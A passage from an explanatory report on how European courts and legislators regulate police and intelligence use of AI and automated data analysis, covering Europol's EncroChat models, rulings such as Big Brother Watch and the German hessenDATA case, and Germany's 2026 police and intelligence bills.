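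The EDPS asked the EU courts on 16 September 2022 to annul the two articles, arguing that they undermined its independence and made its order ineffective. A year later the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed the case without deciding whether the articles were lawful. It found that they did not directly affect the EDPS's own legal situation, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2023). In May 2025 an advocate general, who advises the higher court, argued that the EDPS had the right to sue, according to Riehle's *AG*.

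The Court of Justice disagreed on 17 November 2026. Alexandersson (2026), writing for a Swedish digital rights group, explains the court's reasoning in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* ("EU ruling makes the EU's data protection authority meaningless"). Unlike the EU's main institutions, the EDPS has to show that a law directly affects its own legal position, and it had formally lost none of its powers. Alexandersson objects that the amendment had in practice cancelled a decision the EDPS made under those powers.

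The court did not decide whether the amendment was lawful or whether Europol's use of the old data respects fundamental rights. Under the EU treaties, only the member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge a law without showing that it directly affects them. The Commission proposed the 2022 regulation, the Parliament and the Council adopted it, and the member states can use it to authorise processing. Someone whose messages Europol kept might still raise the question in their own case, but they would first have to find out that Europol had them.

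### Twenty-five more models

Europol used its new powers to plan on a larger scale. A binding internal roadmap from 2023 lists 25 possible models for tasks such as recognising objects, working out where a photograph was taken, spotting deepfakes and extracting biometric features. Many would analyse images, which are also common on seized phones. In February 2025 Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, told lawmakers that the agency had sent the EDPS ten impact assessments, seven of them updates for models already in development.

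The first model that Europol put into use, in October 2023, was EU Cares, which handles reports of suspected child abuse material rather than hacked messages. It downloads reports that technology companies have sent to an American clearing house, compares them with Europol's records and forwards them to national police. It had sent out 780,000 referrals by January 2025. The EDPS found that Europol had not fully assessed the risks of automating this work, which included wrongly identifying someone as an owner or distributor of such material. Europol agreed to mark suspect data as "unconfirmed", much like the labels that the EDPS had requested in 2021. Germany's federal police, which receive reports from the clearing house without using Europol's system, found that 48.3% of the 205,728 they received in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. This suggests how much unreliable material a system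 like EU Cares may pass on, though it does not measure the system's own mistakes.

Consulting the EDPS still has some effect. When Europol wanted to buy NeoFace Watch, a facial recognition system, the EDPS warned that it might be less accurate for children. Europol then excluded children under 12, and the EDPS asked it to run a six-month trial to find an acceptable accuracy threshold.

The 2022 mandate also created the post of fundamental rights officer inside Europol, which the agency filled in 2023. The officer's opinions are not binding. In several of those that Solomon obtained, the officer admitted that no tools yet existed for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights. In November 2024, the month after Europol signed the contract for NeoFace Watch, the officer warned that the system could produce false matches that harm the right to a fair trial. The officer still approved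 it, and urged Europol to disclose its use in cross-border cases. Bárbara Simão of the human rights group Article 19, who reviewed several of the opinions, called the role "institutionally weak".

Members of the European Parliament and national parliaments oversee Europol through the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group. It can ask questions and request documents, but it cannot force Europol to do anything. When it requested a detailed report on the AI programme, Europol sent four pages of general description with no substantive information about the systems. When the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, asked about Europol's transparency, Europol nevertheless cited the group's scrutiny.

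Solomon's journalists had five complaints about access to documents pending with the Ombudsman when they published their investigation. Europol had withheld impact assessments and minutes of board meetings, usually on grounds of public security. It argues that impact assessments contain details that could help criminals. That is plausible for a list of the words a threat model looks for, but much less so for an overall error rate or a test for bias. The Ombudsman found, preliminarily, that Europol had not explained how disclosure would concretely endanger its work. Europol released the 2021 policy only in October 2024, and it blacked out most of the list of staff who may use the tools.

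Europol says its use of personal data is subject to tight supervision and that human experts check any AI output before it goes into analysis. It also complains that consulting the EDPS before deploying a model takes significant time and resources. For the EncroChat models, the EDPS took only six weeks after it received the risk assessment. The longer delay came earlier, while Europol argued about whether it had to submit one. Better records would have shortened the work on both sides.

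### The mandate proposed in 2026

The Commission is trying to widen Europol's powers again. A 2025 amendment had already required member states to share information when they join Europol's operational task forces. On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would also double Europol's staff, according to *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (Stanciuc, 2026). National police would send Europol more data automatically, and could analyse it with Europol's tools on a shared cloud system. The Commission argues that cross-border investigations need faster data sharing and more advanced analysis.

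The proposal would particularly affect people who are not suspects. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, says that Europol could go "fishing for data" on people with no link to an investigation and decide afterwards whether it was relevant. The 2022 mandate already allows some of this for limited periods, so the change is less abrupt than Statewatch suggests. But the Commission also wants to simplify some existing checks, which it describes as administrative burdens, while giving Europol more scope to use machine learning (Alexandersson, 2026, *EU vill ge Europol ännu mer makt över våra personuppgifter*, "EU wants to give Europol even more power over our personal data").

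The legal analysis *With greater power comes no extra accountability* (Bellaert, 2026) finds an ambiguity in the proposal that could matter more than the extra staff. As a general rule, member states would still send Europol the information it needs. But Article 38, on comparing data across countries, would oblige them to send "any data that relates to forms of crime" within Europol's remit, without mentioning necessity. Read literally, this could cover every message in a hacked network where people discuss drugs. Bellaert also criticises the Commission for adding powers without fixing the weaknesses in Europol's accountability.

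In late 2026 the Parliament and the Council had still not agreed on the proposal. They could require Europol to give the EDPS its training records before running a model on people who are not suspects. Such a rule would have revealed the missing EncroChat documentation months before the inspectors arrived.

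## What must a state show before European courts allow such a search?

The EDPS supervises only EU bodies such as Europol. National police forces and intelligence services answer to their own courts, and then to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in Luxembourg. Both European courts have accepted that a state may search large stores of data by machine, as has Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which has looked most closely at the analysis itself. The courts differ on what the state must show first. None of their main cases concerned a language model, so applying the rulings to today's tools takes some interpretation.

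### Bulk interception, stage by stage

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined GCHQ's bulk interception under a law Britain has since replaced. Warrants under that law named no one and let GCHQ copy everything that flowed along certain communication links. The agency chose links likely to carry foreign messages of interest.

The British government argued that it interfered with privacy in a meaningful way only when it selected a message for examination. The court disagreed and divided the process into four stages. First, the services intercept whole streams of traffic and hold them for a time. Software then applies selectors, which may be "strong", such as an email address, or complex queries. Analysts examine what the software selects. Finally, the services keep the results, write reports and share them, sometimes with foreign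 partners.

The right to privacy applies at every stage, but the interference grows with each one. If a service intercepts a message and discards it at once, the court does not consider the interference particularly significant. Storing a message is an interference even if only a computer can make sense of the stored data. The need for safeguards is greatest when the services analyse information about a particular person or an analyst reads the messages. The court thus rejected the argument in Section 4 that no one is affected until a human looks at the messages.

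For phone tapping, the court normally expects the law to list the offences and kinds of people concerned, and the police to have a reasonable suspicion. It relaxed these requirements for bulk interception because intelligence services use it to find unknown threats. Instead, it requires "end-to-end safeguards". The state must assess at each stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government, which need not be a court, must authorise the operation at the outset, knowing its purpose and which communication links the service is likely to tap. Independent supervisors must then follow the operation, and it must be open to review afterwards.

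Selectors caused the most difficulty. The British and Dutch governments said that having to justify them in the authorisation would seriously restrict bulk interception. The court accepted that services use too many selectors, and change them too often, to list them all in advance, but it required the authorisation to name at least the types of selector. When a strong selector belongs to an identifiable person, the service must also record why it is necessary and proportionate, and someone else must check that reason before the service uses it.

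Anyone who suspects that a service has intercepted their messages must be able to complain to an independent body that can order the service to stop the interception and destroy the material. The state does not have to notify people of the interception. The court thought that a complaints system open to everyone might protect people better than notification, since a national security exception could make notification almost meaningless. But people who suspect nothing will not complain, so most of the protection has to come from the supervisors.

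Britain failed several of these tests. A minister authorised the warrants, the applications did not have to name the types of selector, and nobody had to approve a strong selector before an analyst used it. The minister's certificates described what analysts could examine in terms as general as "material providing intelligence on terrorism". Analysts did have to explain each new selector by choosing a reason from a drop-down menu and adding a few words. An official audited these explanations only after the searches, though he wrote in 2016 that their quality impressed him. The judges unanimously found that the regime violated Article 8, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021).

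The court nevertheless agreed with the government that states may use bulk interception. It called the practice a valuable way to identify new threats, and accepted that terrorists, traffickers and hostile states use technology that helps them avoid detection. 11KBW's *judgment given by Grand Chamber of ECtHR in Big Brother Watch* (2021), a note from the chambers of the barrister who represented the government, stresses that states have wide discretion in choosing this kind of surveillance but less in deciding which safeguards are enough.

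### When a model replaces the selector

Suppose an analyst enters the phone number of Rico, the mechanic in Section 2's invented network, as a selector. The analyst can explain the choice in a sentence, a colleague can check the explanation, and both know roughly what the search will return. If the service instead uses a model that scores every message for signs of a planned attack, a huge set of internal numbers selects the messages, and nobody can check those numbers by reading them.

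The court's rules do not forbid machine-learning search, since they allow complex queries, but they protect people less well when it is used. An authorisation that names the type of selector as "messages about planning an attack" would describe what the model is meant to find, but give little indication of what it flags. A service could also flag far more messages by lowering the model's threshold, without changing the authorisation. A more useful authorisation would include the model's version, its threshold, and its error rates for each language it will search.

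The check on strong selectors also has a gap. It applies only when a selector belongs to an identifiable person, and a model that looks for people the service doesn't yet know contains no one's name. A service could therefore treat the model as a complex query and skip the check, although the result may be a list of thousands of people. The obvious remedy is to require a recorded reason and a second person's approval before an analyst first opens a flagged person's messages. The judgment does not require this, because the judges were thinking of selectors that somebody types in.

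A model may also score every message it does not select, as Section 4 described. If the service keeps those scores, it can no longer rely on the court's view that messages discarded at once raise little concern. Keeping them may count as analysing information about a particular person, the stage at which the court thinks people need most protection. If engineers retrain the model every month, supervisors can review an old search only if the service has kept the version that ran it.

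### Screening everyone's traffic data

French law let the intelligence services require phone and internet companies to run software on the traffic and location data of all their users. The authorities set the parameters, and the CJEU said the aim was to detect links that might reveal a terrorist threat. The software did not name anyone at first, but the authorities could later identify the people it flagged. French digital rights groups, including La Quadrature du Net, challenged the law, and the CJEU ruled in October 2020.

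The CJEU held that the screening interfered with fundamental rights whatever the authorities did with the results. It considered the interference particularly serious because the software covered everyone, including people with no connection to terrorism, and because the data could reveal what people read online. The data did not include names, but this made no difference because the authorities could still identify every user from it.

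The CJEU allowed the practice under strict conditions. The state must face a serious threat to its national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, and the screening may last only as long as strictly necessary. A court or an independent body whose decisions are binding must be able to check that the threat exists and that the state is keeping to the conditions. The models must be specific and reliable enough to point to people who might be under reasonable suspicion of taking part in terrorism. They must not discriminate or treat ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health as relevant in themselves, regardless of what a person has done. A person must re-examine the result before the authorities take any measure against someone, such as following their phone in real time. The authorities must also review the models and databases regularly to keep them reliable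 and up to date, and publish general information about the analysis.

The judges gave no figure for "reliable". The hypothetical search of a whole country in Section 3 flagged more than a hundred innocent people for every terrorist it found, so it would be hard to argue that everyone flagged was under reasonable suspicion. For half of those flagged to be terrorists, a tool that found 450 terrorists among 50 million people could wrongly flag only 450 others, or about one innocent person in 111,000. Even SKYNET's reported error rate was about nine times higher than that. If courts took the condition literally, few tools that screen a whole population would pass.

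According to eucrim, the national courts that referred these questions were concerned that earlier case law might have left states without a tool they needed for national security. The ruling partly addressed that concern by permitting screening of the whole population during a serious threat. It allows police forces much less, because drug trafficking and money laundering are not normally threats to national security. The German Bundestag's *On the data protection requirements set out in the CJEU judgment* (2021), a briefing by parliamentary staff, examines whether the same limits would stop companies from permanently scanning communications for evidence of crime, such as images of child abuse.

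The ruling was about the French companies, which screened their customers on the state's orders, so it does not directly settle what police may do when they run software over messages they obtained by hacking a network. A police force could still apply the ruling's conditions on reliable models and human re-examination, which make as much sense for EncroChat messages as for phone records.

### Airline passengers and software that changes its own criteria

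The CJEU's clearest statement on machine learning came in a case in which a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged a system for screening airline passengers. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a special unit in each country. The unit's software compares the data with databases and may also apply "pre-determined criteria" for spotting people who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An officer has to review any match before the unit passes it on.

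In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It added that such systems are so opaque that it might be impossible to find out why the software flagged a passenger. The officer's review would then be pointless, and the passenger could not effectively challenge the result in court.

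The requirement that criteria be pre-determined clearly excludes a model that keeps adjusting itself during use. It is less clear whether it excludes the kind that police forces mostly use, which engineers train on examples and then fix until the next version. The Dutch threat model seems to be of this kind. A fixed model does not change its criteria without human review, so in one sense they are pre-determined. But no person wrote them, and a fixed neural network can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning. The most sensible reading is probably that a unit could use a fixed model only if the reviewing officer could see which facts produced the match. The directive's wording does not bind police searching messages under other laws, but the right to an effective remedy, on which the judges also relied, applies across EU law.

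The CJEU also ruled that units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have placed under alert, because comparing bookings with any database they liked could turn into data mining. The criteria must take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as suspicious ones, so if paying cash counts against someone, a record of regular family visits should be able to count for them. Criteria that look neutral are also unlawful if they disadvantage people of, for example, a particular ethnic origin or religion. A similar rule for messages would make it hard to justify the tool in Section 3, which wrongly flagged speakers of one dialect twice as often as others.

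Officers need clear, objective standards for reviewing matches, since the judges accepted that the system produces a fairly substantial number of false ones. If the review does not find reasonable suspicion, or if the officer has reason to think the match is discriminatory, the unit must not pass it on. This is stricter than a general promise that a human will check the output, like the one Europol made about its EncroChat models, because it specifies what the officer must look for and what to do if it is missing.

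### The German scale

Germany's highest court considered a system that joins the police's own files. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham software and ran it as hessenDATA. By late 2022, 2,099 people had access, and the police used it in around 14,000 cases a year. It drew automatically on three police databases, including the case management system, which holds the names of witnesses, people who filed complaints and people involved in traffic accidents. Police also used it to analyse phone records and data from seized phones. Hamburg had passed a law nearly identical to Hesse's but had not yet used it. Eleven people brought complaints against the two laws, some of them represented by Tobias Singelnstein, whose later warning about Palantir appears in Section 4.

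In *Automated data analysis* (16 February 2023), the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled that analysing stored data interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software processes, even though the police already hold the data lawfully. The right concerned is "informational self-determination", broadly a person's right to decide how others use their data.

The judges gave two reasons, and each leads to its own test. The first is that the analysis reuses data that the police had a particular justification for collecting. Under the German version of purpose limitation, the same authority may generally use the data as a lead in the same kind of task, to protect the same interests. The police may use the data for a new purpose only if they could lawfully collect it again by equally intrusive means. If officers tapped a phone to investigate a murder, they could not use the recordings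 to find a bicycle thief. The rules are stricter for data from bugged homes and hacked devices, which police may reuse only when there is a danger in the individual case.

The other reason is that software can produce new knowledge. The judges noted that purpose limitation dates from a time when people linked data by hand, so the amount of work they could do limited what they found out. Software removes that limit, and in the most serious cases it could produce a near-complete profile of someone "with a single click". The judges therefore required a separate justification for the analysis, with stricter requirements for more intrusive analysis.

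The seriousness of the intrusion depends on the data and the method. It is more serious if the software covers many people who have done nothing to attract attention, if it includes phone location records, or if police add whole databases automatically instead of choosing files for each case. At the hearing, Germany's federal data protection commissioner said that a single query for the phones near a mast brings in around 100,000 pieces of data. The intrusion is less serious if matching takes seconds and people who do not match face no further police action.

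Checking a name against a list is a mild intrusion. An open search is much more serious, especially if it starts without a search term and looks only for statistical oddities. The judges were most concerned about software that rates how dangerous a person is. They allowed police to use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards.

If the intrusion is serious, the state must show that the search protects a particularly weighty interest, such as life, physical safety, liberty or the security of the state. It must also show an *identifiable danger*, which requires specific facts that suggest what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and who may be involved. General experience of how criminals behave is not enough.

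For a less serious intrusion, police may act on an identifiable danger to a less weighty interest, or protect a particularly weighty interest before a danger becomes identifiable. If the law limits the data and methods so tightly that the software reveals no more than officers could realistically find by hand, it may be enough to respect the purpose for which the data was collected. The same applies to software that only looks for dangerous places and produces no information about individuals.

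### Three invented tools

The results below come from applying the judges' general criteria to three hypothetical laws in one German state, each covering one new tool. A court could place the tools slightly differently.

| Tool | Why it is more or less intrusive | What the police must show |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a phone number across police files | It starts from a known fact, and a clerk could do the same work slowly | A reason for the search, and respect for the purpose of each file |
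| Maps a suspect's contacts | It reveals relationships and draws in people who have done nothing | With tight legal limits, an identifiable danger or a particularly weighty interest; without them, both |
| Looks for unusual behaviour in all files | It starts from nobody in particular and creates the suspicion itself | An identifiable danger to a weighty interest such as life |

The phone number tool stays near the bottom of the scale only while the files are ordinary. If they include two years of phone mast records, a match may show where Rico was on a particular night, and the tool has begun to reconstruct his movements.

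How intrusive the contact map is depends largely on how many steps the software may take. If everyone has 50 contacts, a map of Rico's direct contacts covers 50 people. Adding their contacts brings in up to 2,500 more, and a further step adds up to 125,000. A law that stopped the software after one step and required an officer to decide on each further one would greatly reduce the intrusion. The judges mention such limits as a way to lower the threshold.

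Police want a tool that searches for unusual behaviour so they can find dangers they do not know about, but they may use it only once they have specific facts about a danger. Better data would not solve this problem. The judges said that police may not search large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless they have specific grounds in the individual case or the law restricts the method. In practice, this means police cannot use the tool for routine screening. They could still use it after a credible tip about an attack, and they might be allowed to use a version that reported only places, such as streets with many burglaries, even without evidence of a specific danger.

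The scale is awkward to apply to the threat model, which has the strongest claim to saving lives. Once a detective has read and understood Vos's message, there is an identifiable danger, because the message gives the type of crime, the day and the phones involved. The police could then probably use even the most intrusive tool. But the detective needs the model to find the message, and before then nobody can name a suspect or a day.

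A state could try to lower the threshold by allowing the model to flag only threats to life and requiring the police to delete all other scores. This would still not be enough if the messages came from intercepted phones. Before a danger is identifiable, the judges allow police to reuse intercepted messages only where they contain specific leads about a comparably serious threat, and police must separate out everything else before the analysis. They can hardly do that without first searching the messages. Detectives who collected the messages to investigate the same gang face less difficulty, since they can generally use them as leads under the original purpose.

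### Hesse's interim rules

The German Federal Constitutional Court declared the Hamburg provision void but let Hesse keep using its own until new legislation or 30 September 2023, whichever came first. According to the court's official summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the judges took account of how important the tool might be for police work in Hesse. They attached conditions based partly on what the state said its police already did.

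Specific facts had to support a suspicion that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime. The circumstances had to suggest that similar crimes would follow and endanger people's lives, their physical safety or the security of the state. Officers had to confirm this in writing each time and explain why the data could help to prevent the expected crime. The police also had to exclude information from intercepted communications, retrieved phone records, bugged homes, hacked devices, long-term observation, undercover officers and informants.

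Under these conditions, Hesse's police could not have put an intercepted message like Vos's into the system to look for future crimes. They could still have used it to avert a specific danger, under a separate power in the state's law. The judges did not rule on that power because the complaints against it were inadmissible. At the hearing, the state's interior ministry said that its police already used phone records only to avert danger. But about 12,000 of the 14,000 cases a year fell under the power to prevent crime, so the ruling restricted most police use of the system.

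Hesse has since passed a new law, which belongs with the other legislation in Section 7.

### What the states argued, and who objects

The German court accepted much of the states' case, agreeing that the analysis served a legitimate aim and that no milder method would be equally effective. The states had argued that police face growing and increasingly varied streams of data, especially in terrorism and organised crime cases, and cannot find the relevant information in time with ordinary searches. Hesse had justified its law partly by citing the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, which had exposed serious problems with the flow of information between police databases.

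The court rejected the arguments that the police were not using the software fully and that the technology could not yet do what critics feared. It considered what the law allowed, including any future improvements in the software. This was wise, given how much language models have improved since 2023. The states also pointed out that the court had sometimes accepted a requirement that police assess each case individually. The judges agreed, but said this was enough only for milder measures or where the law already set a proper threshold. At the hearing, Hesse's ministry had undermined its own case by explaining that it routinely considered all the data in the system suitable for every search. It also said that nobody in the case files was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because a person became involved as soon as the police documented anything about them.

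Investigators can fairly object that the German threshold suits known plots better than unknown ones. The judges answer that legislators can instead narrow the data and methods allowed. This leaves room for useful tools but does little for a police force that wants to search strangers' intercepted messages.

The complainants' victory was limited. The court did not examine whether the safeguards were adequate for self-learning systems, whether the transparency rules were sufficient, or whether the police respected purpose limitation, because the complainants had not argued these points sufficiently. The hearing nevertheless revealed that the police were not labelling data by source in practice. Without labels, officers can hardly keep intercepted material out of a search, even if the law requires it.

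In 2018 a smaller panel of the Strasbourg court treated access to data as a further interference, separate from collection. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises the court's 2021 judgment for abandoning this view and treating surveillance as a single process that becomes gradually more intrusive. When a search is a separate interference, the state has to justify the search itself. Strasbourg now assesses a surveillance regime as a whole, so strong supervision can make up for broad grounds for collection, and perhaps also for a loosely controlled search. The German approach suits machine learning better, because so much depends on the software that the police choose after they have the data.

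The airline ruling displeased both critics of mass surveillance and governments. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), EDRi regrets that the directive survived. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary, finds that the judges cut back almost all of its central provisions, and asks why they did this while still upholding an instrument of indiscriminate surveillance. The judges had held that, without a terrorist threat, a country may collect data on flights within the EU only for selected routes, travel patterns or airports. A paper by the Council of the EU (2022), in which the national governments sit, warned that the selection would keep changing and would cause technical, organisational and economic problems for airlines and airports.

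The governments' complaint is legitimate, but it concerns cost more than security, since the ruling still lets a country cover all flights while a terrorist threat is genuine and present or foreseeable. The critics' objection is harder to answer, because a state can extend the measure for as long as the threat lasts, and the officials who assess the threat often work for the same government that wants the data. The CJEU requires an independent body to review the decision, but that body will usually depend on the government's intelligence.

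## Which rules have European legislators written, and whom do they exempt?

The German constitutional court's 2023 judgment allows legislators to permit automated analysis of police data if more intrusive analysis is subject to stricter conditions. Since then, Hesse and other states have rewritten their police laws, and the federal government has proposed similar powers for its own police. In November 2026 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed a broad intelligence reform. Britain has a statute on bulk surveillance, and the EU's AI Act regulates the software but exempts systems that serve only national security.

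### The German states

Hesse amended its police law in 2023 and kept hessenDATA, its version of Palantir's Gotham. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the civil rights group behind the first case, filed a new constitutional complaint in June 2024 that is still pending. According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, the new law leaves essential rules to the police. If so, the police can change them without a vote in the state parliament. The court had said that if the conditions for an analysis are easy to meet, the law itself must limit the data and methods.

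The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, sent the Federal Constitutional Court an opinion on the Hesse case in March 2026. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026) criticises the open-ended methods and vague wording, and discusses whether anyone can audit the system.

North Rhine-Westphalia also uses Gotham. GFF challenged the state's law in October 2022, and the state amended it extensively in late 2025. In February 2026 the constitutional court declined to hear the complaint, most likely because it attacked a version of the law that the state had already replaced, so the refusal should not count as approval of the new law.

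GFF's complaint against Bavaria's law, filed in July 2025, is also pending. GFF says the Bavarian police used their Palantir platform, VeRA, for at least a year without a legal basis. In Berlin, the Left Party and the Greens have asked the state's constitutional court to review a police law that covers automated data analysis and training AI on police data, according to *Schlagwort*, a collection of reports by the news site netzpolitik.org.

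Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* ("New game, new luck"), describes a wave of such laws since 2023. He counts almost three dozen earlier rulings on the security agencies' information powers in which the court asked for improvements rather than rejecting the tool entirely. In DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026), Michael Kolain of the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy calls this a game of cat and mouse, in which the interior ministry makes minimal changes after each ruling and a new dispute begins. Events in Hesse support his view. The state passed its first law in 2018 and lost in court in 2023, and at the end of 2026 it is still unclear whether the replacement is constitutional, though the state's police have used the software throughout.

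### The federal bills

The federal government adopted several bills in April 2026 to give its police the same kind of tool. Experts' views on three of them ranged from approval to complete rejection at a hearing of parliament's interior committee on 21 September, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), published by the Bundestag's press service on 20 October, still described the analysis powers as planned, and the Bundestag does not appear to have voted on them since.

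The central text is the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), a government bill for the Federal Criminal Police (BKA) and the Federal Police, who guard borders, railways and airports. The government argues that police cannot otherwise process the growing volume of data, and that software can find links between crimes, people and places. Its main reasons are terrorism and organised crime, and it says officers need answers quickly during an attack. It expects the system to cost about €41 million to build. Licences, operation and maintenance would cost about €21 million in 2027, rising to €27 million a year by 2030.

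The BKA needs specific facts before it may analyse anything. The facts must either support a suspicion that someone has committed an offence for which police may tap phones, or suggest that a particular person will soon commit one. A past offence must also be serious in the individual case, and an expected one must threaten the state, someone's life, health or liberty, or important property. This would rule out routinely screening all files for strangers who look dangerous.

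The court's interim rules for Hesse were narrower. The detectives' union BDK noted that the judges had replaced the phone-tapping list with a shorter one of particularly serious offences. The federal bill returns to the longer list. The government could answer that the Hesse case was about preventing crime, so the judges did not decide which list should apply to solving past crimes. This is a fair point for past crimes but not for crimes that have yet to happen, although for those the bill does require facts about a particular person.

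The difference is greater for intercepted communications. The interim rules excluded them, along with phone records, from crime prevention. The federal bill allows the analysis of any data that the BKA may access for its work, subject to the purpose limitation in the BKA's existing law. A message like Vos's, from the invented network in Section 2, could therefore go into the analysis if German police had intercepted it during a murder investigation and the new purpose was serious enough. The purpose limitation depends on data being labelled by source, and Hesse's police were not using such labels at the time of the 2023 case.

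Besides suspects, the bill allows police to aim the analysis at contacts, possible witnesses and possible victims, unless these people's interests outweigh those of the police. Rohrbach objects that officers would search a very large amount of data to find a small amount of relevant information. The bill forbids a direct connection to the internet or to registers outside policing, such as the civil registry. But officers may import the results of targeted queries to other state registers, even if the queries are automated, and an automated query that runs often enough differs little from a direct connection.

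The bill is neutral about technology, so it permits AI. Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, and other organisations point out in a joint statement that the bill does not exclude systems that keep learning after the police introduce them. The EU's Court of Justice barred such systems from airline passenger screening, and the German court demanded special procedural safeguards for them. The bill's main safeguard is a duty to ensure that discriminatory algorithms neither develop nor come into use, but it contains no test for discrimination and assigns no one outside the police to check. The bill also bans decisions that seriously affect someone and rest only on the software. This is useful, but it would not stop an officer from opening a stranger's file because of a high score.

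A separate clause lets both forces train software on personal data they already hold if anonymising it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For Germany, this would settle whether police may use case data to improve a model, a question the EU's data protection supervisor raised about Europol's EncroChat models. The clause excludes data from bugged homes and hacked devices but not from ordinary phone taps. It isn't obvious whether the exclusion would cover messages that French police obtained by hacking phones and then passed to Germany.

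In a statement on the April drafts, GFF (2026) warned that the police could send their data to private companies for AI training and that nothing protected the data from leaks or misuse. The May bill offers some protection by requiring secrecy undertakings and security measures and by forbidding the police to send data to anyone else for the analysis itself. The objection to training is stronger, because the police may find it hard to check what a company's model has retained.

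### Approval and deletion

The president of the BKA, the president's deputy or an official qualified to be a judge would approve each analysis. In the Federal Police, a head of department could approve it. Neither force would need outside approval. A companion bill would add section 98e to the Code of Criminal Procedure, allowing analysis across separate criminal cases. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* ("The state as digital vassal"), criticises that section for its low thresholds and for not requiring a judge's approval.

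The drafters could have copied the bill's face-matching procedure into its clauses on data analysis. The BKA needs a court order if it wants a company or authority outside the EU to match a face against pictures on the internet. In an emergency its president can decide alone, but the order lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. The government can argue that police already hold the data lawfully, in many cases because a judge approved its collection, and that people could die while police wait for another judge during an attack. The emergency procedure would let police act without that wait.

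They could also have copied the rule that the police must delete the data from a face search immediately unless the search produces a lead. The clauses on analysis set no date for deleting merged data. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* ("Unconstitutional super-database"), argues that merging data is itself a serious intrusion, even before any analysis, because it puts suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into one permanent pool. He considers the powers unconstitutional for this reason alone, since they set no time limits and no threshold for storing someone's data.

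Even if the normal deletion rules still apply to each original file, the pool would shrink only if every deletion also reached the merged copy, and the bill does not require anyone to prove that. Any links and scores that the software had derived from a file before its deletion would also remain.

Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* ("The analysis forgets nothing"), make the simpler proposal that legislators reduce the intrusion by choosing which datasets go into the analysis. The constitutional court explained this option to legislators in detail, and Bergemann and Kinz cannot understand why they so rarely use it. Removing people who merely witnessed a traffic accident would probably hinder investigators very little.

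The Federal Police have meanwhile gained other powers. The Bundestag voted for a new Federal Police Act in July 2026 but had to repeat the vote on 25 September because of a voting mishap. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, then agreed. The act widens telecommunications surveillance and allows live facial recognition at stations and airports. The bill still before parliament would amend it to add the data analysis. Markus Thiel, who teaches public law at the German Police University, told DW that he understood the criticism of the act, but that police need such powers and that he thinks they are basically unproblematic if legislators word them well.

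### Palantir as supplier

Much of the German debate concerns the American company Palantir. Kelber (2026), a former federal data protection commissioner, argues in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* ("Transparent citizens, dependent state") that systems like Palantir's shift power from citizens to the state and from the state to private firms, in the worst case firms outside Europe. Kelber wants open systems that independent experts can inspect and that are subject only to European law. Brüning worries that the technology increasingly helps determine which patterns look suspicious, and so which investigations follow.

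A foreign supplier could raise its prices, withdraw its support or come under pressure from its own government. Switching to a German supplier would remove most of that risk, but its software would merge the same files and might rank the same people too highly. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *A New Operating System of the State*, therefore do not limit their criticism to one company. They think any private platform that shapes what authorities can see may gradually weaken purpose limitation and democratic accountability.

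Police forces that use Gotham reply that it runs on their own servers and solves cases. ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026) mentions murder and child abuse among the crimes it helps to solve. Bavaria had the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology examine the source code, and the state's police announced in 2023 that the institute had found no hidden back doors. That is good evidence against secret access in the version examined, but it does not help a state that wants to stop using the product after building years of work around it.

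Hesse's licence is due to end in 2027, so the state may soon find out how hard it is to leave its current supplier. The federal bill names no supplier, and GFF points out that the police could still choose Gotham. A sensible condition for any purchase would be that the police can export their data, including the links officers have added, in a format that another company's software can read.

### The intelligence services

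According to the think tank interface, Germany's intelligence services had been expanding automated analysis for more than ten years without specific legal rules, which it argued did not meet constitutional minimum requirements. On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed a reform that provides such rules. The vote was 308 to 190 with 71 abstentions, nearly all of them Greens (Bundestag, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, 2026). In August the government expected the new powers to begin in early 2027.

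The reform covers Germany's foreign intelligence service (BND) and its domestic one, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz (BfV). The BfV may use AI to analyse data and match faces with pictures on the internet, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026). It can also read data from devices, monitor encrypted communications, and demand information from payment companies, online platforms and car makers. More of this material will now reach the same analysts and software.

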